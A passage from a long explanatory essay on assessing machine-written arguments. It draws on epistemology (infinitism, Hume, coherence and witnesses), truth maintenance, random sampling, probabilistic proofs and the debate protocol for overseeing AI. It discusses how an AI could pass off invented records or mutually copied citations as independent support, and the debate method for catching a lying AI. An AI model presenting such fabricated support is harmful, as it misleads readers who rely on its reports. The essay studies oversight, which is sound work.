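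It may also help with a dilemma that Michael Bergmann put to Klein. If only justified beliefs can justify others, infinitists must require infinitely many actual beliefs, which nobody has. If unjustified beliefs can justify others too, infinitism becomes the view that chains may rest on unjustified foundations. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that a person can stop once a further reason would change the result too little to matter for their purposes. The person can calculate that stopping point, which doesn't depend on how obvious the last reason seems.

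The answer doesn't apply to endless chains in which each reason strictly entails the next claim. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that such a chain doesn't determine the probability of its conclusion. Sosa's chain of beliefs about perfect numbers is of this kind, so their result is consistent with the verdict that the chain alone justifies none of the beliefs.

Critics object that the conditional probabilities, a and b, need grounds of their own. In the story about Barbara, the values 0.99 and 0.04 come from long laboratory research. They are claims about the world, and anyone who relies on them needs a reason to think they are correct. If those reasons end somewhere, the chain still has foundations, but they support its links instead of its first claim. Otherwise, a new regress begins at every link.

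Small errors in these values can also have large effects. If a is between 0.98 and 0.995, and b between 0.02 and 0.06, the settled value could be anything from 0.50 to 0.92. Atkinson and Peijnenburg regard probabilistic support as necessary but not sufficient for justification. The critics' point is decisive for readers of machine-written arguments, because a report can't establish its own values of a and b. Readers have to get them elsewhere, for example from models' measured error rates on similar steps and from how often conclusions of that kind turn out to be true anyway.

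### Routes that share a premise

Most justification graphs contain more than one route to the conclusion, which should make the conclusion more likely to be right. Suppose either the strain reading or the sag reading alone would be enough to show that the girder is losing stiffness, and each inference has a 0.9 chance of being good. But both readings are compared with last year's "under the same traffic", so both rely on a single traffic count that has a 0.8 chance of being right.

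Taken separately, each route has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of holding up. Someone who treated the two as independent would calculate the chance that at least one holds up like this:

1 − (1 − 0.72)² = 0.92

This is wrong because it lets the traffic count fail for one route and succeed for the other. There is only one count. If it is right, at least one inference is good with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and if it is wrong, both routes fail. The correct figure is:

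0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792

Adding more routes of the same kind barely raises the probability. With ten of them, the mistaken calculation gives 0.999997, while the correct answer is still just under 0.8. How strongly the agreement of several witnesses supports a claim depends on the same issue.

An engineer who finds the shared premise also knows what to check. Becoming certain of one of the two inferences would raise the conclusion's probability only from 0.792 to 0.8, while raising confidence in the traffic count from 0.8 to 0.95 would bring it to 0.94. A reader who checked claims at random would probably miss the count, which might not be in the report.

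These figures give the chance that at least one route in the report is good. The girder could be losing stiffness even if both routes fail, so the chance that the conclusion is true may be somewhat higher.

### Hume's doubts about doubts

The engineer's estimate that 99% of steps are right could itself be mistaken. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that doubts of this sort would destroy all belief if people followed them through. He begins the section *Of Scepticism with Regard to Reason* by observing that the rules of arithmetic are infallible but the people who apply them aren't, so confidence in a long calculation should depend on how often such calculations have gone wrong before. Merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. A mathematician becomes more confident of a proof with each rereading, and more confident still when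 friends approve of it.

But a judgement about one's own reliability is fallible too. Hume claims that reason therefore requires us to judge how reliable that judgement is, then how reliable this second judgement is, and so on. Each new doubt weakens the original belief. He argues that nothing finite can survive endless reductions, so the result must be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

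Hume didn't think this happens to anyone. After a round or two, the thinking becomes strained and loses its influence on the mind. He took the survival of belief as a sign that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

Thomas Reid replied in *Reasoning* (1785) that checking a judgement can strengthen it. If someone goes over one of Euclid's proofs several times and judges a mistake very unlikely, they have more reason to trust the proof than before. Similarly, an inquiry that clears a witness's character strengthens the testimony. Reid adds that infinitely many reductions can have a finite total, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. He also denies that any rule of logic requires the endless series of reductions. When a judgement looks doubtful, the sensible response is to examine the evidence again.

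Millican develops this last objection with an example in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*. Someone has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. They have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to them. This gives them a good reason to estimate their reliability. If they then wonder whether 95% is the right figure, they should recount their past results. Estimating how good they are at making such estimates would help only if they had a record of earlier estimates and some independent way of telling which were accurate. Hardly anyone has such a record, and at still higher levels there is no data at all. Even if they found grounds for lowering 95% to 92%, their answer would still be far more likely than any alternative.

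Millican concludes that we are not rationally required to continue the series, and that Hume departed from his own principle of judging a method by its past results.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, allow the series of doubts to continue but correct the arithmetic. They imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who has added the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and got 500,500. Commentators have often taken Hume to be multiplying probabilities, which again leaves out a term, the probability that Maurice's answer is right although his confidence in his calculation is misplaced. This could happen if, for instance, two slips cancelled out.

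If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5 at every level, successive doubts lower Maurice's confidence from 0.9 to 0.86, then to 0.844, and so on towards 5/6. If a is 0.8, b is 0.3 and each round starts from even odds, his confidence instead rises from 0.55 towards 0.6. In both cases, the effect of each further doubt shrinks towards zero.

Millican finds it hard to reconcile this reading with the importance Hume gave the argument. The reading still shows that endless doubt needn't reduce a probability to zero. But nobody has evidence for the values of a and b at the fifth or sixth level of doubt, so Millican's objection is more useful in practice. A model's rating of its own confidence is informative if people have compared earlier ratings with results. Asking the model how confident it is in that rating adds no information unless someone has tested those answers as well.

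### How long proofs survive errors

The product rule implies that mathematicians should hardly ever get a long proof right. On what philosophers call the standard view, an ordinary written proof is correct only if a formal proof of the same theorem exists. Avigad accepts this view but sees a difficulty, because even a simple result in number theory can take thousands of formal inferences, and one bad inference invalidates a formal proof. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) points out that the proofs in leading journals have gaps, unstated assumptions and sometimes small mistakes, yet seem to establish their theorems very reliably.

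Avigad's explanation is that mathematicians write proofs in ways that make them robust, much as engineers design machines to tolerate faults. One of the three strategies he describes is to reduce the information a reader has to check. A proof that closely follows a familiar one needs attention only where the two differ. For example, the proof that whole numbers can be broken down into primes in only one way also works, with few changes, for the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole.

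Another strategy is to make errors easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jon Borwein showed a computer's answer to a complicated sum. Every term was zero or more, but the answer was negative. Borwein considered such an obvious mistake a good feature of the program, because people tend to accept wrong answers that look right. Mathematicians get a similar benefit from stating a lemma, a smaller result used within a proof, as generally as they can. If a more general lemma is false, a reader can find a counterexample more easily.

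The remaining strategy is redundancy. If a result can be reached in three independent ways, each with a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. Dividing a proof into separate lemmas also helps, because an author can often repair or replace one without changing the rest. Mathematicians can therefore credit a paper with proving a theorem even if it misstates a lemma, provided the repair is minor.

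In the terms used earlier, a robust proof has a high value of b, so its theorem is likely to be true even if the text contains an error. Suppose a 100-step proof has a 37% chance of being error-free, and the theorem has a 95% chance of being true if the proof does contain an error. The probability that the theorem is true is then 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.95, or about 0.97.

The 95% in that example is an assumption, much easier to defend for some errors than for others. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) distinguishes trivial errors, which leave a proof that anyone can correct, from serious ones, which make it debatable whether the text was ever a proof. Mathematicians have long experience of which errors in human work are trivial, but much less experience with machine-written papers. A single sign error was enough to invalidate three of OpenAI's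 papers.

Philosophers disagree about what Avigad's account shows. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, argues that Avigad's observations suit critics of the standard view just as well as its defenders. That dispute is about what makes a proof correct, and a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the theorem does not need to settle it. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) reaches a related conclusion, that a proof's structure can lead people to firm belief even when they know they are fallible, but such belief is only as good as that structure.

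Machine-written arguments can imitate all three strategies without getting the same protection. Language models write fluently, so their mistakes often look right, which is the opposite of what Borwein valued. A model can also produce three proofs of a theorem, but all three may use the same false lemma. If each proof has an independent 25% chance of failing, and the shared lemma has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is about 11%, compared with 1.6% if they shared no lemma.

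## Theory of mutual support and circular reasoning

Three proofs that rely on the same false lemma will agree with one another and may all be wrong. Three inspectors who examined a bridge separately would deserve more trust if they agreed. Given some facts about the sources, one can use probability theory to calculate how much more.

### Witnesses who agree

In 1946 C. I. Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may barely confirm the story, but Lewis held that their agreement can make it highly probable. Suppose each witness is k times as likely to assert p if p is true as if p is false. If n independent witnesses all assert p, then:

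odds on p afterwards = odds on p before × kⁿ

The table starts from even odds, a probability of 0.5.

| Ten witnesses who all assert p | Odds multiplied by | Probability of p |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 1.5 times likelier to assert p if it is true | 57.7 | 0.98 |
| One such witness and nine who copy the first | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Independent, each equally likely to assert p either way | 1 | 0.50 |

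Witnesses are independent here if, given that p is true, one witness's report does not affect the chance that another asserts p, and the same holds given that p is false. Honest witnesses to an event tend to agree, but only because the event influenced each of them.

Even a slight chance that witnesses copied one another greatly weakens the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose each witness asserts p 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false, and there is a 1% chance that nine of them copied the tenth. Their agreement then raises the probability of p to only 0.74, or to 0.62 if the chance of copying is 10%. Ten independent witnesses this unreliable would seldom all agree, so their agreement is evidence of copying.

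Lewis also pointed out that a false witness has many stories to choose from. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit only 10% of the time, spreading the wrong answers evenly over the other 99. If two independent witnesses name the same person, the chance that they are right is 55%, and with three it is 93%. These results depend on the mistakes being scattered. Language models that learned from similar text may favour the same wrong answer, and only experiments can show how often they do.

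BonJour, in his coherentist period, thought that agreement could support a story even if the witnesses had no credibility to begin with. Lewis disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that Lewis was right if independence is defined as above. If one witness's report leaves the probability of p unchanged, that witness must be equally likely to assert p whether p is true or false. Each report then multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of them together leaves the odds unchanged.

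Michael Huemer published the first argument of this kind in 1997 but later decided that it didn't refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that coherentists can accept a weaker kind of independence. For example, suppose there are two witnesses. When p is true, both assert it 40% of the time, neither does 40% of the time, and each is alone in asserting it 10% of the time. When p is false, all four outcomes are equally likely. Hearing only one witness assert p then leaves its probability unchanged, but hearing both assert it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.62. The probability rises by the same amount if neither witness asserts p, which no coherentist wants.

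Huemer avoids this by redefining a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of p unchanged when the other witness does not agree. But before anyone has heard the other witness, agreement is still possible. If agreement would raise the probability of p and lack of agreement would leave it unchanged, a single report must already raise it somewhat. The witnesses therefore have some initial credibility, in the sense that mattered to Lewis. Huemer thinks the mathematics does not refute coherentism, but he finds the theory implausible.

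### Whether more coherence means more truth

The claims in a report usually differ from one another and fit together to varying degrees. A measure of coherence is called truth conducive if a higher score always means that the claims are more likely to all be true. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence is not truth conducive.

*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) retells a detective story. A detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent but less likely to all be true, because the larger set includes another claim that could be false.

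Trenton Merricks replied in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* that what matters is whether each particular belief becomes less likely to be true. The belief that Dunnit is guilty presumably becomes more likely once the twin explains the alibi. Charles Cross also argues, in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), that the example does not count against BonJour's theory.

Olsson objects that Klein and Warfield calculate the probability of the claims without considering that someone believes or reports them. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with three reports about an animal called Tweety: that it is a bird, that it can't fly, and that it is a penguin. Suppose that 2% of the animals it might be are flightless birds (1.8% are penguins), 96% are either flying birds or flightless animals of other kinds, and the remaining 2% are neither birds nor flightless. Before any reports,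 "flightless bird" is more probable than "penguin". Suppose also that each report is independent and five times as likely if true as if false. The first two reports have a 9% chance of both being true, because together they conflict with most of what people know about birds. After the third report, the chance that all three are true is 32%. A larger and more coherent set of reports can therefore be more likely to be true than a smaller one.

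### The impossibility results

This left open whether some measure of coherence might be truth conducive in favourable conditions. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that four plausible assumptions conflict:

- The coherence of a set of claims depends only on the probabilities of those claims and their combinations.
- Coherence applies to sets of any size.
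- Any two sets can be ranked by coherence.
- The more coherent set is the more credible one, other things being equal.

They assume that the sources are independent, partly reliable and all equally reliable. Let x be the chance that a source makes a report if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false. Then:

P(all n claims true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

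Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims, here called S and T. "Other things being equal" means that both sets have the same x and the same a₀, the prior probability that every claim is true.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | All true if x = 0.1 | All true if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

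T is more likely to be true than S when the sources are fairly reliable, but less likely when they are less reliable. A coherence measure that ignores reliability must rank T and S the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. For sets of only two claims, fixing both x and a₀ removes the conflict.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a similar result for two independent witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each witness is either completely reliable, with probability r, or completely unreliable and no better than chance. If the claim has prior probability h, its probability after both reports is:

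(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

If r, the prior probability that each witness is reliable, is 0.05, their agreement raises a claim with a prior probability of 0.1 to 0.21, and one with a prior of 0.4 to 0.46. If r is 0.8, the less expected claim ends up slightly more probable, at 0.995 against 0.988. Agreement on something surprising is good evidence that the witnesses are reliable, but only if there was already a fair chance that they were. Olsson concludes that no coherence measure can be truth conducive here if it ever gives two cases of perfect agreement different scores. A measure that gives all such cases the same score escapes the theorem, but it can't help anyone tell which agreement to trust.

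Olsson also thinks that Bovens and Hartmann claim too much, because a measure could give S and T equal coherence scores. This objection works only if equally coherent sets may differ in probability when other things are equal, which Bovens and Hartmann's definition of truth conduciveness does not allow.

Coherentists have several replies. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked, since some pairs may not be comparable. Schupbach (2007) argues in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* that their result depends on a questionable choice of what to hold equal. Huemer would also hold each separate claim's prior probability equal, which blocks the proof. This is reasonable up to a point, but according to the encyclopedia, adding enough such conditions would make coherence truth conducive by definition.

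Another reply is that coherence can be a useful guide to truth without being right every time. According to the encyclopedia, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, choose between measures by how well they track truth. They propose a measure that compares the overlap among a set of claims with the overlap they would have if they were unrelated, and find that it does better than the alternatives they tested. They argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is lacking.

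This seems right about reports from separate sources, and it matches ordinary practice. Coherence gives much less support to a single machine-written report, because all its claims have the same author. Huemer makes a related point that two witnesses who each assert A provide more evidence than a single assertion would, but one witness who asserts A twice does not. Incoherence in a machine-written report is more informative than coherence, because two contradictory claims can't both be true, whoever wrote them.

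### Finding loops

A computer can find circular support in a justification graph without using probabilities. An algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 groups the claims into strongly connected components. Two claims belong to the same component if a path of arrows leads from each to the other, so any component with more than one claim contains a loop.

The program follows the arrows and numbers each claim when it first reaches it. It keeps a list of the claims it has not yet assigned to a component and, for each one, finds the lowest-numbered claim on the list that it leads back to. If a claim leads back to nothing earlier than itself, that claim and every claim still listed after it form a component.

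In the second version of the bridge report, the program can start from the strain reading and number R1 as 1, M1 as 2, C (the conclusion) as 3, I (the invented inspection record) as 4 and M2 as 5. The arrow from M2 leads back to C, so C, I and M2 form one component. M1, R1 and R2 each form a component of their own. The first version has no arrow from C to I, so every component contains a single claim. The running time grows in proportion to the number of claims and arrows, so the method works on very large graphs.

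A loop doesn't always mean that support is missing. Suppose an inspector photographed the crack, and the record cites both the photograph and the draft. The loop is still there, but the photograph is enough to support the record.

Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, can tell these cases apart. They record the reasons for each of a program's conclusions so that it can revise them when a premise turns out to be false. A simple version of the test for well-founded support has three stages:

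1. Retract every claim.
2. Restore the leaves.
3. Restore any claim that follows by some step from claims already restored, and repeat until nothing changes.

In the first version of the bridge report, the test restores all six claims. In the second, it restores R1 and R2, then M1, and then stops, because M2 depends on I, I depends on C, and C depends on both M1 and M2. If we add the photograph as a leaf that supports I, the test restores I, then M2, then C, even though the loop remains.

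Retracting everything first is important. If a program began by accepting all six claims and removed only those with no accepted support, it would remove nothing from the second version, because C, I and M2 support one another.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 system instead labels each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions sufficient to derive it. In the first version, the label for C is {R1, R2, I}, so the engineer can see that C depends on those three leaves. In the second version, C has no such set. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Neither system can check whether the leaves are true, and both assume that the steps are good.

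### Counting the same evidence twice

Claims can support each other without faulty reasoning. If a crack makes a high strain reading more likely, a high reading makes a crack more likely. A careless reasoner could use the reading to raise the probability of a crack, use the crack to raise confidence in the reading, and then repeat both steps.

Abram Demski discusses this mistake in the forum essay *Circular Reasoning*, using a comparison by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. People standing in a line can count themselves by passing along a number and each adding 1. If they stand in a ring and nobody stops the count, it comes round again and they count themselves twice. Belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of claims, similarly passes evidence between neighbouring claims. It gives exact answers when the network has no loops, because no claim receives its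 own evidence back.

Suppose one piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by 1.5, then returns through a loop at full strength. If the claim starts at even odds and the evidence is counted ten times, the claim's probability rises to 0.98, the same as for ten independent witnesses of that strength. The correct probability is 0.6, because the evidence should count only once. If the links in the loop are weaker, less comes back each time and the probability may level off, but it can still be much too high.

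For this purpose, the direction of the arrows in a loop doesn't matter. The two sensor readings that depended on one traffic count form a loop, because the traffic count supports the claim of lost stiffness through both readings. Tarjan's algorithm would not detect this loop, since no path of arrows returns to its start. The argument would also pass the test for well-founded support, since both routes start from the traffic count. An argument can therefore pass both tests for circularity and still count the same evidence twice.

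### Circles that ordinary language hides

These algorithms work on a graph that someone has to draw from the text. The arrow from C to I is not in the text of the second bridge report, so a program that read only the report would draw I as a leaf, find no loop, and restore all six claims.

Paraphrase can hide a circle even when the whole argument is written out. A report might recommend closing a bridge because it is no longer fit to carry traffic, and the support given for this, forty pages earlier, might be that responsible engineers would not keep it open. That is nearly the same as claiming that the bridge should close, but a program that compares only wording will treat the two claims as separate. Merging distinct claims because they are worded alike causes the opposite mistake. In a proof by induction, the claim for 10 may rest on the claim for 9, which rests on the claim for 8, and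 so on down to a case proved directly. Treating these as a single claim would make the proof wrongly appear circular.

Sources can also copy one another. An encyclopaedia states something without a reference, a newspaper repeats it, and an editor later cites the newspaper in the encyclopaedia. A reader who finds both sees two sources that agree. If the graph treats the old and new versions of the encyclopaedia entry as separate claims, it won't contain a loop. It will show a chain that goes back to the original statement, which will look like an ordinary leaf even though it has no evidence behind it.

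The bridge case has the same problem. If the draft's conclusion and the final conclusion are separate claims, the graph contains no loop. The fault then appears as a bad inference from "a draft recommends closing the bridge" to "the girder has a crack".

Language models make this kind of copying harder to trace. One model may write a web page that another retrieves and cites, or that becomes part of a later model's training data. The second model's report then includes a citation that looks independent, and there may be no record of the connection. Ten such citations could all come from one guess, so a reader who can't trace them should not multiply their odds as if they were independent.

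The most useful question about a leaf is therefore whether it would have been different if the conclusion were false. If the girder had been sound, a real inspection would probably have found no crack, but the invented record would still have contained one.

### Whether some circles are acceptable

Demski argues that circular reasoning does not deserve its bad reputation. It is logically valid, since A implies A. It usually fails to persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion, but people also give reasons to explain what they think. Demski's example is Bob, who believes in God because of the Bible and believes the Bible because God inspired it. Demski says that someone who disagrees with Bob should challenge his premises rather than the structure of his argument.

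Demski also claims that a valid circular argument is slight evidence for its conclusion. If the Bible had said that its author was an all-knowing deceiver, Bob's reasons for trusting it would have undermined themselves. Because they could have failed in this way but didn't, they deserve slightly more credence than before.

Demski also thinks that circular reasoning is hard to avoid, because any foundation can be questioned, and answering the questions uses the same kind of reasoning as everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Demski discusses, accepts something similar about trusting one's own mind, since people can examine how reliable their reasoning is only by reasoning. Yudkowsky distinguishes such "reflective loops" from ordinary circular logic, but Demski doubts that he has fully explained the difference.

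One reader of the essay replied that it dismisses foundationalism too quickly. Foundationalists look for beliefs that need no further support once someone fully understands them, and reaching that understanding may take a lot of work. They don't choose arbitrary beliefs and exempt them from questioning. Showing that people have to clarify a principle before they find it plausible doesn't show that its justification is circular.

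A more damaging reply starts from Demski's concession, in a footnote, that circularity plays no special part in the evidence. Any route through a system of beliefs might have revealed a contradiction, so finding none is slightly encouraging whether or not the route is a circle. The reader's support comes from looking for a contradiction and finding none. That observation is a leaf outside the circle, and a truth maintenance system could accept it as one.

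How strongly the absence of contradictions supports an account depends on how often false accounts also lack them. Suppose true accounts never contain contradictions. If half of false accounts do, finding none doubles the odds that the account is true. If a fluent model's false reports are free of contradictions 98% of the time, finding none multiplies those odds by only 1.02.

Demski accepts that coherence can rule out some belief systems but can't show which of the remaining ones is true. That may be enough for Bob, who is examining beliefs he already holds. But the council's engineer has not yet accepted that the bridge should close, and Demski agrees that a circular argument should not usually convince someone in that position.

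## Complexity theory: what checking a sample can show

Someone who can't read a whole argument can still pick some of its steps at random and check those thoroughly. If they find no errors, how strongly that supports the argument depends mostly on how many bad steps a faulty argument would contain.

Take an argument of 10,000 steps and a reader who checks 300 of them. If one step is bad, the chance of finding it is 300/10,000, or 3%. If 100 steps are bad, each check has about a 1% chance of landing on one, so the chance of finding at least one is:

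1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of the steps are bad. But 1% of this argument is 100 steps, and a single bad step in a deductive chain is enough to break the support for the conclusion. If only one step were bad, the reader would have to check 9,500 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### When a sample is enough

Sampling suits conclusions that would still hold despite some errors. A report might conclude that most trials of a drug found it effective, on the grounds that 400 of 600 did. If the conclusion is false, at most 300 trials were favourable, so the report has misdescribed at least 100 of the 400. Checking one of those 400 at random then has at least a 25% chance of exposing an error, and eleven checks raise that minimum to about 96%. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, contrast this case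 with a bare majority. If the report had counted only 301 favourable trials, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the reader would have to check all 301.

The trials have to be independent for this to work. If they all relied on a blood test that overstates the benefit, the reader could confirm that the report describes every trial correctly and still be misled about the drug.

Sampling also works when errors tend to come in large numbers. A model that invents one reference may invent dozens. Suppose a reader knows from experience that half of a model's 10,000-step arguments are flawless and the other half contain 100 bad steps each. If the reader checks 300 sampled steps of a new argument and finds no errors, the chance that it is flawless rises from 50% to about 95%. If the faulty arguments contained only one bad step each, the same result would raise the chance to just 51%.

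A careless sampling method can miss errors that are clustered. If all 100 bad steps are in one of the argument's 100 equal chapters, 300 steps drawn at random from the whole text will include a bad one about 95% of the time. Reading three whole chapters chosen at random takes the same effort but finds the errors only 3% of the time.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

A single error in a proof is hard to find by sampling because it occupies only one place. Computer scientists discovered how to rewrite proofs so that an error affects most of the text. The method uses polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power of x, and two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points.

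As a toy example, suppose a proof consists of the four numbers 3, 1, 4 and 1. Its author finds the polynomial of degree 3 or less that takes these values at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and lists its values at every whole number from 0 to 100. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 is kept. If someone alters one of the four original numbers and makes a new list, the two lists will agree at the three unaltered points and differ at the other 98. Comparing the two long lists at one random position would reveal the change 97% of the time, compared with 25% for the four-number versions.

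A real checker has no correct list for comparison. It has to test, from a few places, whether the list comes from a polynomial of low degree and whether the numbers behind it form a valid proof. According to the PCP theorem, which dates from 1992, this is possible for every kind of statement in the class NP. (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof".) A kind of statement belongs to NP if every true statement of that kind has a proof that a computer can check in a time polynomial in the statement's length, n. For each such kind there is an efficient checking program with these properties:

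- It uses at most c·log₂ n random bits and reads at most k bits of the proof, where c and k are constants that don't depend on n.
- If the statement is true, there is a proof that the program always accepts.
- If the statement is false, the program rejects every supposed proof at least half the time.

Running the program twenty times with fresh random bits reduces the chance of accepting a false statement to 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The twenty runs read at most 20k bits in total, however long the proof is.

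The limit on randomness also restricts where the program can look. With c·log₂ n random bits, the program has only nᶜ possible runs, so someone with enough time could try them all and remove the remaining doubt. The AI model Gemini uses this fact in a proof printed in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a test of models on textbook problems.

Most of the work falls to the proof's author, who needs a complete proof before encoding it, and the encoded version is longer than the original. The theorem also applies only to formal statements. In mathematics, such a statement could be "this claim has a formal proof of at most m lines", where n counts those lines as well as the symbols in the claim. The encoding doesn't work on ordinary prose, so someone must first translate the claim into a formal language and find a formal proof. A program can also check every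 line of a formal proof, so spot-checking mainly helps when a full check would take too much computing.

Acceptance is strong evidence that the theorem has a proof, though the submitted text may still contain a few errors. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to believe the theorem, but it is little use for the bridge report. Encoding the report would preserve the invented inspection record just as it would a real one, and no formal rule determines whether two sensor readings are enough to show that a girder is losing stiffness.

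### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier by answering its questions, rather than just handing over a written proof. The verifier doesn't trust the prover and chooses its questions partly at random. A standard example is the sum-check protocol, invented by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, uses it to explain the original proof of the PCP theorem.

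Suppose the prover wants to convince the verifier of the sum of g(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the correct sum is 9. The arithmetic is again modulo 101.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 9 and sends s₁(x) = 2x² + 3x + 2, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 2 + 7 = 9, picks a random number, say 5, and calculates s₁(5) = 67.
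3. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 67, and sends s₂(y) = 17y + 25, which is g(5, y).
4. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 25 + 42 = 67, picks another random number, say 3, and calculates s₂(3) = 76.
5. The verifier works out g(5, 3) = 25 + 45 + 6 = 76 directly from the formula. The results match, so the verifier accepts.

A dishonest prover might claim that the sum is 10. The correct s₁ would fail the check in step 2, so the prover must send a false one, such as 2x² + 4x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. At the random point 5 it equals 72, but the correct value is 67. The prover must now support 72 with another false polynomial, such as 22y + 25. At the random point 3 this equals 91, but the verifier calculates that g(5, 3) is 76 and rejects the claim.

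The dishonest prover escapes only if the verifier randomly picks a number at which a false polynomial agrees with the correct one. At most two of the 101 numbers allow this in the first round and one in the second, so the chance of escape is at most about 3%. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of the general theorem. The verifier always accepts a true claim, and accepts a false one with probability at most the number of variables times the degree, divided by how many numbers the verifier can choose from. With a prime of about 2⁶¹ in place of 101, this bound would be about two in a billion billion in this example.

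*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains the two-variable case by working backwards. The match in step 5 makes it very likely that s₂ was correct, and therefore that 67 was too. Since 67 was the value of s₁ at a random point, s₁ was very probably correct, and so was the sum.

The protocol is useful for large sums. A sum over 40 variables has more than a trillion terms, but the verifier needs only 40 rounds and one direct calculation of g. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the protocol as converting a claim about 2ᴺ values into a claim about one value at a random point. Using similar methods, Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs can verify the answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

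The verifier can do the last step only because g has a formula. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results don't carry over to a computation that has to consult something with no formula, such as a person's judgement or the web. No interactive proof can handle all such computations efficiently. If the result depends on every consultation being right, the verifier has to check them all.

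Chen and colleagues show that interactive proofs can still work if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A prover who wants to change the result must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so the number of answers to check depends mainly on 1/ε rather than on the length of the computation. They consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because a result that one person's mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a computation more robust.

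### Debate between two systems

Adding a second prover is another way to handle human judgement. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, with a reward for winning.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Alice has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. If the two figures add up to 26, at least one is wrong. If Alice answers 15 and 11, Bob objects to the 11. Alice then divides the range from 50 to 99 in the same way, Bob objects to one half, and so on. After seven divisions the dispute is about a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

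The debate follows a single path through the full argument, which covers every number in the range. In a justification graph, this path runs from the conclusion back to one disputed step or leaf. Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. This result, unlike the one for interactive proofs, still holds when the judge relies on human judgement or another source that has no formula.

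Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If there are a million operations, 20 bits are enough to identify Bob's choice. The judge then reads three more bits: the operation's two inputs and its result. Checking a few operations at random would almost certainly miss a single error among a million. Debate does better because Bob has already searched the whole computation.

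The result therefore depends on Bob's ability to find the error. Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that experiments must settle whether this holds in a given setting. They also have doubts about judges, and give the example of two systems that debate a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, until they disagree about only one inference. The judge might be able to check the logic of that inference without understanding the terms, but they expect readers to be uneasy with this idea.

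### Flaws that nobody can find

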